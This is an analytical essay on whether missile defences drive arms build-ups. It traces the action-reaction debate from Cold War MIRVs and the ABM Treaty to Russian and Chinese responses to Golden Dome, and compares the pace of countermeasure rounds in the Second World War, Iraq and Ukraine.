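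Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, quote this history to support a stronger conclusion. Their study, for the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American research institute, covers the period from the late 1960s to the present. They accept that the two countries influenced each other, but reject the view that American programmes were the main cause of Soviet ones, and say they found no evidence that American restraint led to Soviet restraint. Their evidence includes interviews with more than a dozen former senior American officials, several of whom were scathing about the action-reaction idea. These officials are much better placed to explain why the United States bought a weapon than why the Soviet Union did. On the Soviet side, the study cites 1995 research for the Pentagon, which concluded that the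 Soviet Union responded to American technological advances, but that the size of its build-up owed more to the needs of its own arms industry.

### More spending or different weapons?

Whether missile defences raised total spending on arms is a separate question from whether they changed which weapons countries bought. The American evidence that they raised spending is poor. Wohlstetter's *Rivals, But No "Race"* showed that spending on strategic forces fell from over $19 billion a year in the peak years between 1956 and 1961 to $6.77 billion in 1974, both in 1974 dollars. The total explosive power of the strategic stockpile in 1972 was two-fifths of its peak. The United States deployed MIRVs and started work on its own missile defence during this decline.

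The falling total rules out a spiral in American spending, but it doesn't show that missile defence cost nothing. Much of the saving came from retiring bombers and scrapping air defences, and without MIRVs spending might have fallen faster. Minuteman III alone cost about $12 billion to acquire, when the annual defence budget was not much over $50 billion. But MIRVs also helped McNamara resist demands for more missiles and silos, which would have cost money. Nobody can say with much confidence whether the Soviet defences raised or lowered American spending.

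There is better evidence that defences changed which weapons the United States bought. The Navy wanted its new missile to reach defended cities, and the Pentagon chose to send more real warheads because it doubted that decoys would work. Between about 1960 and 1972, the number of American offensive warheads grew by roughly half, while their average explosive power fell by more than three quarters. Some of that change would have happened anyway, since smaller, more accurate warheads are also better for attacking a long list of military targets. Missile defence was one cause among several, and it probably mattered most in 1963 and 1964.

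### The ABM Treaty as a test

If fear of missile defences was driving the growth in warheads, a ban on large defences should have slowed that growth. The ABM Treaty of 1972 comes close to a test of this. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two sites each, one around the capital and one beside a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors per site. It also restricted the development of new systems. In 1974 the two countries agreed to a limit of one site each. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, where its defence operated from October 1975 to February 1976.

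According to the treaty's preamble, limits on missile defence would be "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told the Senate much the same. The number of Soviet strategic nuclear weapons then rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s, according to estimates that Trachtenberg and colleagues cite. They argue that the treaty helped the build-up by sparing the Soviet Union an expensive contest in a field where the Americans were ahead. Nikolai Detinov, a Soviet defence official who worked on arms control, also thought the treaty had left the Soviet Union with considerably more offensive weapons than it would otherwise have had.

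The growth in warheads after the 1972 treaty is strong evidence against the expectation that limiting defences would also limit missiles, but weaker evidence about what started the build-up. The United States already had MIRVs in 1972, and Garwin recalled that "we did not really consider giving them up" when the threat of a large Soviet missile defence disappeared. The first Soviet ICBMs with MIRVs, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, began flight tests in 1972 and 1973, so design work must have begun well before the treaty. According to a review in South Asian Voices' *SAV Review Series*, the Russian specialists Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin argue that the United States developed MIRVs to counter the early Soviet missile defence, and that this pushed the Soviet Union to develop its own. If they are right, some of the growth after 1972 was a delayed result of the defences of the 1960s.

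The treaty also came with a five-year agreement that limited offensive launchers but not the warheads on them. A country that wanted more warheads therefore had a strong incentive to put more of them on each missile. The Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* concludes that the agreement spurred the arms race and led to a sizeable build-up. The United States also did not show the general restraint that Warnke asked for, since the Senate approved the 1972 agreements only in exchange for an extensive programme of new American weapons. The treaty therefore did not test Warnke's proposal, because the two countries gave up large defences but kept improving their missiles.

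The contest over penetration aids also continued after the treaty. The Pentagon's main programme was still running in 1978, although its published total of $1.9 billion doesn't separate spending before the treaty from spending after it. Continuing was prudent, because either country could withdraw on six months' notice and a new decoy took years to develop. Britain had reason to continue with Chevaline because the treaty left the interceptors around Moscow in place.

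### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of 1983, which the press called Star Wars, proposed a much larger shield than the one around Moscow, but it was a research programme and there was not yet a defence to evade. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used Soviet official documents to study the Soviet response. He found that Soviet officials took the programme seriously but soon saw ways to avoid a technological race with the United States. They concentrated on advanced missiles that would have evaded the shield and anti-satellite weapons that could have destroyed the parts of it in orbit.

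Podvig concludes from his documents that Reagan's programme complicated arms-control talks and did not discourage the Soviet Union from investing in missiles. This evidence counts against the claim by some of Reagan's supporters that the programme forced the Soviet Union to make concessions. Soviet diplomats meanwhile tried to restrain the American build-up by negotiation. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) describes how they defined strategic stability as preserving each country's vulnerability to the other, which was hard to reconcile with a national shield.

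The total Soviet nuclear stockpile peaked in the mid-1980s, only a few years after Reagan's speech, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the shield started a new race to build more weapons. This is weak evidence, though, because the Soviet economy was failing, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted arms reductions for his own reasons, and the United States never deployed the shield. The plan more clearly affected what Soviet designers worked on, and some of their projects continued after the Soviet Union collapsed.

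## How have Russia and China responded to US missile defence since 2002?

Soviet engineers spent much of the 1980s preparing for a US missile shield that was never deployed. In 2002 President Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which allowed the United States to put the first long-range interceptors into silos in Alaska in 2004. Brown (2025) recalls in *What Will the U.S. Golden Dome Missile Defense Mean for Russia?* that American officials told Moscow for years that this system, known as GMD, was only meant to stop a few missiles from North Korea or Iran. Moscow never fully accepted this explanation.

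The numbers support the American account in Russia's case. If GMD fires four interceptors at each warhead, its 44 interceptors can engage only 11 warheads. *A Misleading Metaphor* (Costlow, Peters and Balzer, 2023) puts Russia's deployed strategic warheads at about 1,550, so the system could stop fewer than one in a hundred. China had more reason to worry, because in 2002 the Pentagon estimated that it had about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, and 11 is more than half of that.

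Neither country could assume that the number of interceptors would stay at 44, since the treaty no longer limited it. *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* (Obering, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to have 64, with the first of a new type arriving in 2028. It also reports that one version of the SM-3, a smaller interceptor that the United States uses to protect its allies in Europe, has hit an ICBM-class target in a test. A planner who assumes the worst would therefore count this version of the SM-3 as well.

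### Four Russian weapons

In March 2018, less than three weeks before a presidential election, Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons that he said no defence could stop. He called them Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty and the interceptors that followed. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, a War on the Rocks article opposing the Golden Dome missile shield, explains how four of these weapons would get past it.

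Avangard is a glide vehicle that is launched by a rocket and then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere towards its target. It largely avoids the American interceptors in Alaska and California, which hit warheads coasting through space. It would not avoid the interceptors in the shield the United States is planning, which would destroy the rocket while its engines were still burning. Soviet designers began work on a glide vehicle in the 1980s in response to Reagan's proposed shield, long before the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty. Russia declared its first Avangard regiment operational in December 2019. It claims that the vehicle flies at over 20 times the speed of sound, but nobody has independently confirmed this, according to PRO TV Chișinău's *Armele nucleare cu care Putin amenința Occidentul, în impas*.

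Sarmat is a very large ICBM that can carry 10 to 15 warheads, by official Russian figures. Its engines burn out quickly, which would help against a boost-phase defence, though the United States does not yet have one against Russian ICBMs. It also has the range to attack from the south rather than over the North Pole, the route American defenders expect. LB.ua's *Росія почала розгортати міжконтинентальні ракети "Сармат"* (2026) dates the start of work on Sarmat to the early 2000s and describes it as a replacement for the Voyevoda, a Soviet missile in service since 1988.

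Russia planned to have its Sarmat missile in service in 2018, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), but the first full-range flight took place only in April 2022. Tests failed in February 2023, September 2024 and November 2025, and the last failure destroyed the launch pad. A second flight succeeded in May 2026. Satellite pictures from June 2026 show a loading vehicle beside an open silo at Uzhur, in Siberia, with its platform raised and empty. *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service* (Shoaib, 2026) reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London research institute, thinks crews may already have put part of a missile into the silo. No missile is visible in the pictures, so Sarmat was probably close to service in late 2026.

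Poseidon and Burevestnik bypass US missile defences. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a large nuclear warhead, meant for coastal cities, and missile defences can't intercept it. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile with supposedly unlimited range, so it could approach from any direction, and it stays in the atmosphere, below the interceptors' reach. Russia has worked on such novel weapons since the early 2000s, according to Raymond Wang and Lachlan MacKenzie in CSIS's *Golden Dome for America*, but they don't give a separate starting date for either. A failed Burevestnik test in 2019 reportedly killed five engineers. Both weapons were still in development in May 2025, when Brown described them. Putin announced successful tests of both that October, but late in 2026 PRO TV Chișinău was still reporting serious technical problems and delays across the group of weapons he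 had advertised.

Russian announcements are a poor guide to which weapons Russia can use. *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM* (Mutalov, 2024) notes that officials were already claiming Sarmat was on combat duty when one of the missiles blew up at its test site in September 2024. Russia also called its Kinzhal missile impossible to intercept, but Ukraine says it has intercepted several.

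Russia is also working on ways to attack the defence itself. American officials say it is developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon that could disable many orbiting interceptors at once. The weapon would also wreck many civilian satellites, and putting it in orbit would break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

### China's build-up

China has expanded its nuclear arsenal much faster than Russia. Andrea Yaffe, then the Pentagon official overseeing missile-defence policy, told the Senate in May 2025 that, by official American estimates, China had about 400 silo-based and mobile ICBMs, some of which could carry several warheads (*Written Statement of Ms. Andrea Yaffe*, 2025). American intelligence expected China to have more than 1,000 operational nuclear warheads by 2030. Obering cites a higher private estimate of 460 ICBMs, with 300 silos.

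The silos help more missiles survive a first strike, though they don't help warheads get past interceptors. Multiple warheads then help the surviving missiles overload the defence. Two other Chinese projects offer more direct evidence of evasion. Yaffe listed a long-range glide vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead, and a fractional orbital bombardment system. The latter puts a warhead into low orbit and brings it down before it completes an orbit, so it can arrive from an undefended direction. China tested one in 2021. The Soviet Union had developed the same kind of weapon in the 1960s.

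It is hard to say when China decided on any of this, and Yaffe complained about its lack of transparency. The Chinese government says little about its reasons, though it accuses the United States of seeking "absolute security" at other countries' expense. Chinese scholars have been franker, and Wang and MacKenzie report that even before Golden Dome, some argued that China had to restore mutually assured destruction. Xi Jinping's public position, which he repeated in November 2026, is that the world should completely ban nuclear weapons and eventually destroy them, but his missile programme is at odds with that position.

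### A shield against everybody

President Trump's executive order of January 2025 dropped the old assurance that American defences were aimed only at small states. It called for a defence against missiles "from peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", where "peer" and "near-peer" mean Russia and China. It also called for ways to stop missiles before launch.

Putin and Xi responded to Golden Dome in a joint statement on May 8, 2025. *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) compares it with a 2019 joint statement that objected to American missile defence only briefly. The 2025 statement was much longer and described a scenario in which the United States would attack Russian or Chinese nuclear forces first, perhaps with precise conventional weapons, and then use Golden Dome to intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". McNamara had worried about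 the same combination of a first strike and missile defence in the 1960s.

The Pentagon has since described a smaller system. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said its priority was defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. A first stage, due by 2028, would link existing systems, and a second, due by 2035, would add new technology.

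Russia and China have so far had only a plan to react to, and the space-based interceptors that worry Moscow most may never be deployed. Flight tests are not due to begin until 2027. According to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump*, a Romanian report based on Bloomberg's, Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with the interceptors if they cost too much, and Democrats who doubt the plan take control of Congress in January.

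Russia has also gained more legal freedom to react. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, reached the end of its term in February 2026 with no successor. Russia can now put more warheads on the missiles it already has, which is the quickest way to overload a shield. The treaty's expiry was not itself a response to Golden Dome. In their joint statement, Russia and China claimed that the shield put "hardly surmountable obstacles" in the way of arms control, but they also had other disputes with the United States. China broke off nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan, and the United States suspended its talks with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

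In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limiting weapons (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). But Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

Two weeks later, Reuters reported that China had tried to shoot down a missile from orbit in late October, according to *Dünya’dan fırlatıldı uzaydan hedef alındı! Çin’in gizli testi ABD’yi alarma geçirdi* in the Turkish newspaper Takvim. Reuters cited three unnamed sources, and it is not known whether the shot hit. The Pentagon confirmed that it knew of a test, while the Chinese embassy in Washington said it was unaware of one. If the report is right, China is copying the American plan for a space-based defence as well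 as looking for ways round it. The weapon might also be able to hit American interceptors in orbit. China probably began the work before Trump's order, since it seems unlikely to have designed and launched such a weapon in the 21 months that followed.

### Did the shield cause the build-up?

The best evidence that missile defence influenced Russia is a pledge that predates Putin's new weapons. According to Wang and MacKenzie, he privately promised in 2000 to answer an American shield with asymmetric countermeasures, which would evade the shield instead of matching it. Because he made the promise in private and before the United States left the treaty, it is hard to dismiss as a later excuse. But not every weapon in his 2018 speech necessarily came out of that pledge.

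Russia would probably have built Sarmat even without US missile defence, because it needed to replace the Voyevoda. Russia has extended the service lives of its liquid-fuelled ICBMs by more than 20 years, and LB.ua reports that their age may explain why it hurried to deploy Sarmat after only two successful flights. Sarmat's fast-burning engines and southern route are more likely to be responses to missile defence. US defences may therefore have influenced Sarmat's design without being the reason for the missile, much as Soviet defences influenced American MIRVs.

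Poseidon and Burevestnik are harder to explain without US missile defence. Obering cites an estimate that Russia has 330 ICBMs and 192 submarine-launched missiles. Against 44 US interceptors, those missiles are a far simpler way to reach an American city. A nuclear-powered torpedo such as Poseidon makes sense mainly for a government that fears much better missile defence in future or wants something spectacular to show its voters.

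China's case depends on what its planners are afraid of. Suppose China wants 20 warheads to reach the United States, each missile carries one, and the shield stops 11 of them. Suppose also that an American first strike would destroy nine missiles in ten on the ground. (The 20 and the nine in ten are invented.)

| Missiles China needs | No first strike | After a first strike |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 20 | 200 |
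| 44 interceptors | 31 | 310 |

If China fears only the shield, it needs 11 more missiles. If it also fears a first strike, it needs 110 more to offset the same shield, because only one missile in ten would survive the strike. A small shield can therefore justify a large increase, so the joint statement's scenario is not just rhetoric. But most of the 310 missiles are for surviving a first strike, and China would want those even if the United States scrapped every interceptor.

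Costlow and colleagues, who work at American research institutes that favour stronger nuclear forces, attribute China's nuclear build-up mainly to a change in what Xi wanted rather than to the United States. China was content with a small arsenal for half a century while the superpowers built enormous ones. The American stockpile has shrunk by over 80% since the Berlin Wall fell, and the Biden administration showed no wish to expand homeland defences, yet China began to build quickly in those years. Costlow and colleagues call this "inaction-action".

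Their argument counts strongly against the idea that each American step sets off a Chinese one, but less strongly against the idea of a slow response, because the interceptors stayed in Alaska while American conventional missiles, which might help in a first strike, improved. Anyone who defends the idea of a slow response still has to explain why China waited more than fifteen years after the first interceptors arrived. Otherwise, Wohlstetter's complaint about tautology applies.

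Golden Dome could enlarge the Russian and Chinese programmes that predate it, but it cannot have started them. Wang and MacKenzie expect both countries to do more of what they are already doing instead of inventing new kinds of weapon. They also think that China will see the shield as "a vindication, rather than an effect," of its decision to build up. If they are right, Golden Dome will strengthen the position of Chinese officials who already wanted more missiles, and it will be very hard to separate its effect on the build-up from theirs.

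### The case for building it anyway

Supporters of Golden Dome say the United States would gain little by holding back. Clayton Swope and Melissa Dalton, in CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, point out that China has tripled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and that Russia was fielding new weapons long before Trump's order. They don't believe either country wants a stable balance. In their view, China wants to dominate, and Russia invaded Ukraine to overturn the balance in Europe. Both countries have objected to American missile defences for years, so a more modest design would not satisfy them.

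Swope and Dalton accept that Russia and China may build weapons to counter the shield, but they don't think this is a reason to give it up. They argue that other countries are surely trying to detect stealth aircraft, yet nobody concludes that the United States should stop flying them.

A shield can be useful without stopping everything. Obering, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, wants one good enough to make an attacker doubt that an attack would work. The worst outcome for an attacker is to fail and then suffer retaliation. Such a shield matters most against small attacks. American officials said in 2015 that Russian doctrine included using a few nuclear weapons to frighten an opponent into backing down. If a shield could stop a few, Russia would have to launch many, which would be a much more dangerous decision. Yaffe says a shield would also give a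 president time to decide how to respond and help American forces survive to retaliate.

North Korea is another reason. American military intelligence expects it to have 50 ICBMs by 2035, more than the present system could shoot down even if every interceptor worked.

Supporters also think the technology has changed since Reagan's time. Launching satellites costs far less, and SpaceX alone has more than 8,000 in low orbit. Interceptors in space could hit missiles before they release their decoys, and could reduce a large attack so that the other layers have fewer missiles to stop. Missile defences have also worked in real wars. Yaffe cites the two Iranian attacks on Israel in 2024, and Obering believes defences have saved hundreds or thousands of lives in the Middle East. Swope and Dalton hope the shield will persuade Russia and China to resume negotiations.

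The argument about small attacks is the best of these and fits Guetlein's priorities well, but it supports a smaller shield than the one in the executive order. The wars in the Middle East are weaker evidence because the defenders there faced missiles with much shorter ranges than an ICBM's. Russia and China were already building, but this shows only that Golden Dome didn't start the build-up. War on the Rocks argues that even a shield that doesn't work will make the build-up worse, because opponents plan for what the shield might become. Their responses may also make accidents more likely. China is reportedly considering keeping its long-range missiles at higher alert, which would make them harder to destroy on the ground but easier to launch by mistake.

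### Telling a cause from a pretext

Dated records of decisions would be the best evidence of whether US missile defence drove Russian and Chinese choices. Podvig could study the Soviet response to Reagan's missile defence plans because he had Soviet documents, but nobody outside has comparable papers from Putin's government or Xi's. A Chinese file showing whether the leadership approved the new silos because of American interceptors, or for other reasons such as Taiwan or national prestige, would be far stronger evidence than any joint statement. Costlow and colleagues want the Pentagon to commission a new history of the competition from 1973 onwards, using secret as well as public sources.

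Without such records, the designs offer some evidence of whether a weapon was built in response to missile defence. Giving up warheads to carry decoys, or taking a longer route to avoid radars, makes sense only if the missile's builders take the defence seriously. A new silo or an extra warhead is weaker evidence because it could serve many other purposes.

Russia also has around 2,000 nuclear weapons for use closer to home, against about 200 on the American side. A shield over the United States doesn't affect these weapons, so American interceptors in Alaska can't explain them. Similarly, if China's regional missiles grow as fast as its ICBMs, the shield is probably not the main reason for either increase. Growth concentrated in glide vehicles and orbital weapons would be stronger evidence that China is responding to the shield.

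Russia and China could partly settle whether American missile defence is a real motive for their weapons programmes or only a pretext by offering to limit particular weapons in exchange for limits on the defences. A government using the shield only as a pretext would not want that deal, because it would lose both the weapons and its excuse for building them.

The most practical test of whether the US shield is driving Russian weapons development may come in 2027, if Congress cuts the interceptors in space. Russia is working on the Yars-M, a new ICBM whose warheads separate on their own guided stages, which would greatly complicate a boost-phase defence. If Russia slowed that work after the cut, it would be good evidence that the shield was driving the programme. If nothing changed, that would favour the supporters of Golden Dome but not settle the question. Wang and MacKenzie expect the plan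 to influence Russian and Chinese forces even if the next president drops it, because both countries already see it as a sign of US intentions.

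## How does the cycle run when a round takes weeks instead of years?

The United States has never fired its Alaska interceptors at a Russian or Chinese missile, so Russia and China have to guess whether their countermeasures would work. In a war, each side finds out every night whether its countermeasures work and can try something else within weeks. A full round still tends to take months, because each new countermeasure has to be built in quantity and sent to the front.

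### Window

In the early 1940s Germany defended itself against British night bombers with the Kammhuber Line, a chain of sectors in which ground radars guided fighters to the bombers. In May 1942 the RAF began overloading individual sectors by sending its bombers through a few of them in one dense stream. That year British scientists also developed Window, an early kind of chaff that used strips of metallised paper to hide bombers among false radar echoes.

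Britain then kept Window secret. By early 1943 tests had shown that it would work very well, but according to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*, the government feared that Germany would copy it and jam British radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Operation Gomorrah* says that Bomber Command held it back for more than a year and first used it over Hamburg on the night of July 24–25, 1943. By then Britain had less to lose from a German copy. A History.com item reposted on RallyPoint says that German bombing had killed 167 British civilians that July, while the first Hamburg raid killed more than 1,500 Germans.

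Britain lost 12 of the 791 aircraft it sent to Hamburg that night, or 1.5%, but losses soon rose. German commanders sent up day fighters to hunt by searchlight instead of waiting for radar guidance. Engineers modified the radars to distinguish aircraft from the strips, and the Germans learned to follow the bombers by the signals their navigation and jamming equipment gave off. Between November 1943 and March 1944, in the Battle of Berlin, Bomber Command lost 500 aircraft, a loss rate of 5.8%. A crew's chance of surviving 30 raids, roughly a full tour of duty, would have been 63% at the Hamburg rate and 17% at the Berlin rate.

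Some of that difference is because Berlin is much further from England than Hamburg, so the bombers spent longer over defended territory. One night over Hamburg is also a small sample. But the recovery was real, and in early 1944 the RAF had to withdraw a third of its bombers from operations.

The RAF kept dropping Window until the end of the war. The old German method would presumably have worked again if the RAF had stopped, so Window was still useful after Germany had adapted to it.

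If the defender needs a few months to answer a countermeasure, the attacker gets about that long an advantage no matter when it first uses the countermeasure. This favours saving it until those months matter most. But the attacker's bombers go on being shot down in the meantime, and the defender may find an answer before the countermeasure is used.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq

Roadside bombs at one point caused over 60% of American combat casualties in Iraq. Insurgents set off many of them by radio, so American troops began carrying jammers. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2011), from an unofficial military news site, dates the first jammer, Warlock, to 2003 and says that later versions added more frequencies and better software. By 2008 a vehicle jammer cost about $77,000 and troops could reprogram it, according to StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2008). Insurgents moved to triggers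 that didn't use radio, which jammers couldn't block even with new software.

Congress had appropriated over $16 billion for the Pentagon's counter-bomb agency by the end of fiscal year 2009, according to *Warfighter Support* (2009), testimony from GAO, the American government's audit office. Roadside bombs then still accounted for almost 40% of attacks on coalition forces in Iraq, although their use there had begun to decline. Erwin's *Wasteful spending in the war against roadside bombs* reports that GAO later counted 1,340 separate counter-bomb programmes across the Pentagon and the armed services, and that nobody seemed to be keeping track of them.

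Most of the bombs killed nobody. StrategyPage estimated in 2008 that insurgents in Iraq laid nearly 40 bombs for every American they killed. In Afghanistan in 2010, more than 9,000 devices killed 368 coalition troops, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011), about one death for every 24 devices. These ratios leave out the wounded, who far outnumbered the dead.

They also can't show how much the jammers contributed, because the troops had better armoured vehicles, more training and better intelligence too. *House Questions Joint IED Success Claims* (2008) describes a congressional report that asked for "real metrics" of the agency's success or failure. According to Inside Defense, GAO later found that the agency still had no reliable way to measure its overall effectiveness.

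StrategyPage makes a plausible case that the jammers kept protecting convoys from radio-triggered bombs even after the insurgents had found other triggers. If the Army had switched the jammers off, the insurgents could have gone back to radio. A defence can therefore be worth keeping even if it stops very few current attacks.

### Jamming and drones in Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a much larger contest over radio signals. Russian jamming of satellite navigation reportedly made several American guided shells and bombs far less accurate. Both armies also jammed the radio links that pilots use to steer small drones. They responded with drones that steer themselves for the last part of the flight, and with drones that receive the pilot's commands through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block.

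Defenders went back to stopping drones physically, with nets, guns and other drones. EUISS (2026), the European Union's security research institute, describes a layered Ukrainian defence that combines jamming with anti-aircraft guns, interceptor drones, listening devices and missiles. Ukraine also targeted the supply of parts. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XVIII* (Welsch, 2026) lists fibre-optic plants among the Russian industrial sites that Ukraine attacked in 2025. Jamming remained useful, and Welsch's next monthly report credits a Ukrainian system called Lima with making Russia's Kinzhal missiles miss by a wide margin.

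The best measurements come from the long-range drones Russia sends against cities. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 98% in February 2025 to 80% in October, according to Unmanned Airspace, in a year when Russia launched more than four times as many drones as in 2024. By May 2026 the rate had recovered to 91.5%.

Russia then switched to faster drones. The jet-powered Geran-4 flies about three times as fast as the propeller-driven Geran-2. Observers first saw it in the summer of 2025, serial production began in January 2026, and by July Russia was using it regularly. *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026) attributes a fall in the interception rate, from 90.1% in June to 86.8% in July, mainly to the faster models. Ukrainian crews told the BBC that some of the Russian drones had become too fast for their interceptor drones. By late November, according to President Zelensky, Ukraine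 was shooting down about 70% of the jet-powered drones (UA.News, *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones*, 2026).

After Russia introduced the new drones, a larger share got through, but it launched fewer, so the number getting through barely changed. Russia launched about 7,500 long-range drones in May, of which 634 got through, and only 4,861 in July, of which about 640 got through at that month's interception rate. Welsch thinks launches fell mainly because production was switched to faster jet models, which need scarce engines or expensive Chinese imports. More may get through once production recovers.

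### Manoeuvring missiles

Ballistic missiles are much harder to stop. Russia's main one is the Iskander-M, with a range of about 500 km, and Ukraine relies on the American Patriot system to intercept it. *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (Ukrainska Pravda, 2025) relays an October 2025 Financial Times report that Russia had probably modified the Iskander-M and the Kinzhal to dive steeply or manoeuvre near the end of their flight. The report gave interception rates of 37% for August and 6% for September. Roaten's *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences* cites a Ukrainian defence attaché who also blamed changed trajectories.

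The 6% figure is shaky. Welsch's monthly counts for the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, imply that Russia fired only about 32 ballistic missiles that September. Six per cent of 32 is two missiles, so a few more interceptions in a single night would have raised the rate sharply. Kyiv Post's *Russian Missile Bombardment Exploits Ukraine Air Defense Ammo Shortages* (2026) counts 15 of 43 missiles stopped between August 21 and September 20, which fits the 6% only if nearly all the interceptions came in August.

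*Iskander*, an analysis from the British defence research institute RUSI, gives data for longer periods. Ukraine intercepted 20 of 128 ballistic missiles from January 2025 until the summer, 67 of 179 from June to September, and 14 of 78 in the first 24 days of October. The October rate of 18% was about half the summer's 37%, but close to the 16% from earlier in the year. Ukraine's air force had been talking about improved Russian missiles since May, according to The War Zone's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*, and its best months for interceptions came after that.

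RUSI considers three explanations for the decline. The first is a higher, steeper flight path, which would give up some range but bring the missile down faster, and doubling a missile's speed quadruples the force available for turning. The second is better decoys, which would fit the reports of a software change, but there is no firm evidence that the decoys have improved. RUSI finds the third explanation, larger salvos, unconvincing because Ukraine seemed to do better when more missiles came at once.

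The interception rate has since risen and fallen several times. The figures up to July 2026 come from Welsch. The last row is a Kyiv Post calculation reported in UNIAN's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російських балістичних ракет за три місяці*, and it includes hypersonic missiles.

| Period | Ballistic missiles intercepted | Reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 44% | Before the reported drop |
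| October 2025 | About 15% | Changed flight paths |
| January 2026 | Nearly 40% | Possible delivery of interceptors |
| April 2026 | 17% | Interceptors used up in the Iran war |
| June 2026 | 41% | Rate collapses in early July |
| July 2026 | 28% | Shortage and a steeper final dive |
| September–November 2026 | 8% | American deliveries held up |

The Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026) suggests that a delivery of new interceptors may explain the recovery in January, although it also looks like the result of a successful repair, which the makers of Patriot were working on with Ukraine. A Bloomberg analysis in Hindustan Times, *Ukraine's air shield depletes without US interceptors as Russia escalates attack*, found that interception rates in 2026 broadly followed the deliveries that Zelensky announced. Across three large attacks, the rate fell from 44% on June 15 to 17% on July 2 and zero on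 July 6. Russia is unlikely to have improved its missiles that much in three weeks.

By the autumn, the shortage of interceptors could account for nearly all of the missiles that got through. Ukraine received an average of 12 Patriot interceptors a month from the United States in 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky says US delays on Patriot missiles are 'difficult to understand'* (2026). Russia fired an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles in 83 days, or about 120 a month. If all 12 interceptors had hit, Ukraine would have stopped 10% of the missiles, and it actually stopped 8%. Ukraine had some interceptors from other sources, but nobody can judge from these months whether the steeper dive defeats a fully loaded Patriot battery.

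### Running out of interceptors

The shortage is partly a result of the American and Israeli war with Iran in 2026, which used up large numbers of interceptors for Patriot and THAAD, another American missile defence. Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) estimates that the American stock of Patriot interceptors fell by at least 65% from its prewar level. The Pentagon says it still has a deep arsenal.

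Patriot interceptors are expensive and slow to replace. In October 2026 the United States approved selling Ukraine 500 PAC-3s, the type best suited to ballistic missiles, for about $2.1 billion, or $4.2 million each. Zelensky says Ukraine needs about 350 interceptors a month, according to TSN's *Лишь две из 16 баллистических ракет сбила ПВО*. That many would cost nearly $1.5 billion a month at the same price. Ukraine would need 4,200 a year, while Lockheed Martin delivered a little over 600 of its latest PAC-3 model to all its customers in 2025.

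Russia has cheaper ways to use up Ukraine's interceptors. Its new Banderol, a cross between a drone and a cruise missile, costs about a tenth as much as a Patriot interceptor, according to Welsch. If Ukraine fired one interceptor at each, the marginal cost ratio would be 0.1, far in the attacker's favour. Ukraine stopped more than 80% of Banderol attacks in early August, and it has a strong incentive to use cheaper weapons than the Patriot to do so. Russia has also raised production of the Iskander-M to around 65 a month, partly by pausing production of the Kinzhal. Ukrainian intelligence thinks Moscow made this change to exploit the shortage.

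Russia can therefore overload the defence simply by continuing to fire. Ukraine has responded by trying to destroy launchers and factories so that it has fewer missiles to intercept.

Even a few interceptors may be worth more against an attacker that needs to succeed early. RUSI found that Ukraine tended to stop either all the missiles in an attack or none. In 36 of the 50 attacks between June and September 2025 it stopped none, while six engagements accounted for 77% of its successes. A Russian planner therefore can't use the average interception rate to work out how many missiles to fire at a target. This matters little in Ukraine, where Russia can try again the next night. In a war with NATO, Russia would be a requirement attacker, because it would have to be sure of destroying certain targets early. RUSI argues that even limited defences could deny it that certainty.

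### What sets the pace

Three of these rounds have dates that allow a rough measurement.

| Change by the attacker | Defender's recovery | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Window, July 1943 | Heavy bomber losses over Berlin from November 1943 | About 4 months |
| Changed missile flight paths, September 2025 | Interceptions back to nearly 40% in January 2026 | About 4 months, perhaps because of new interceptors |
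| Jet-powered drones in regular use, July 2026 | About 70% shot down in November 2026 | About 4 months |

The agreement is probably a coincidence. The dates record when somebody published a figure, which may be well after the defence improved, and the contest over jammers in Iraq had no such clear beginning or end. Still, the rounds are far shorter than the decade or more that a major missile programme takes.

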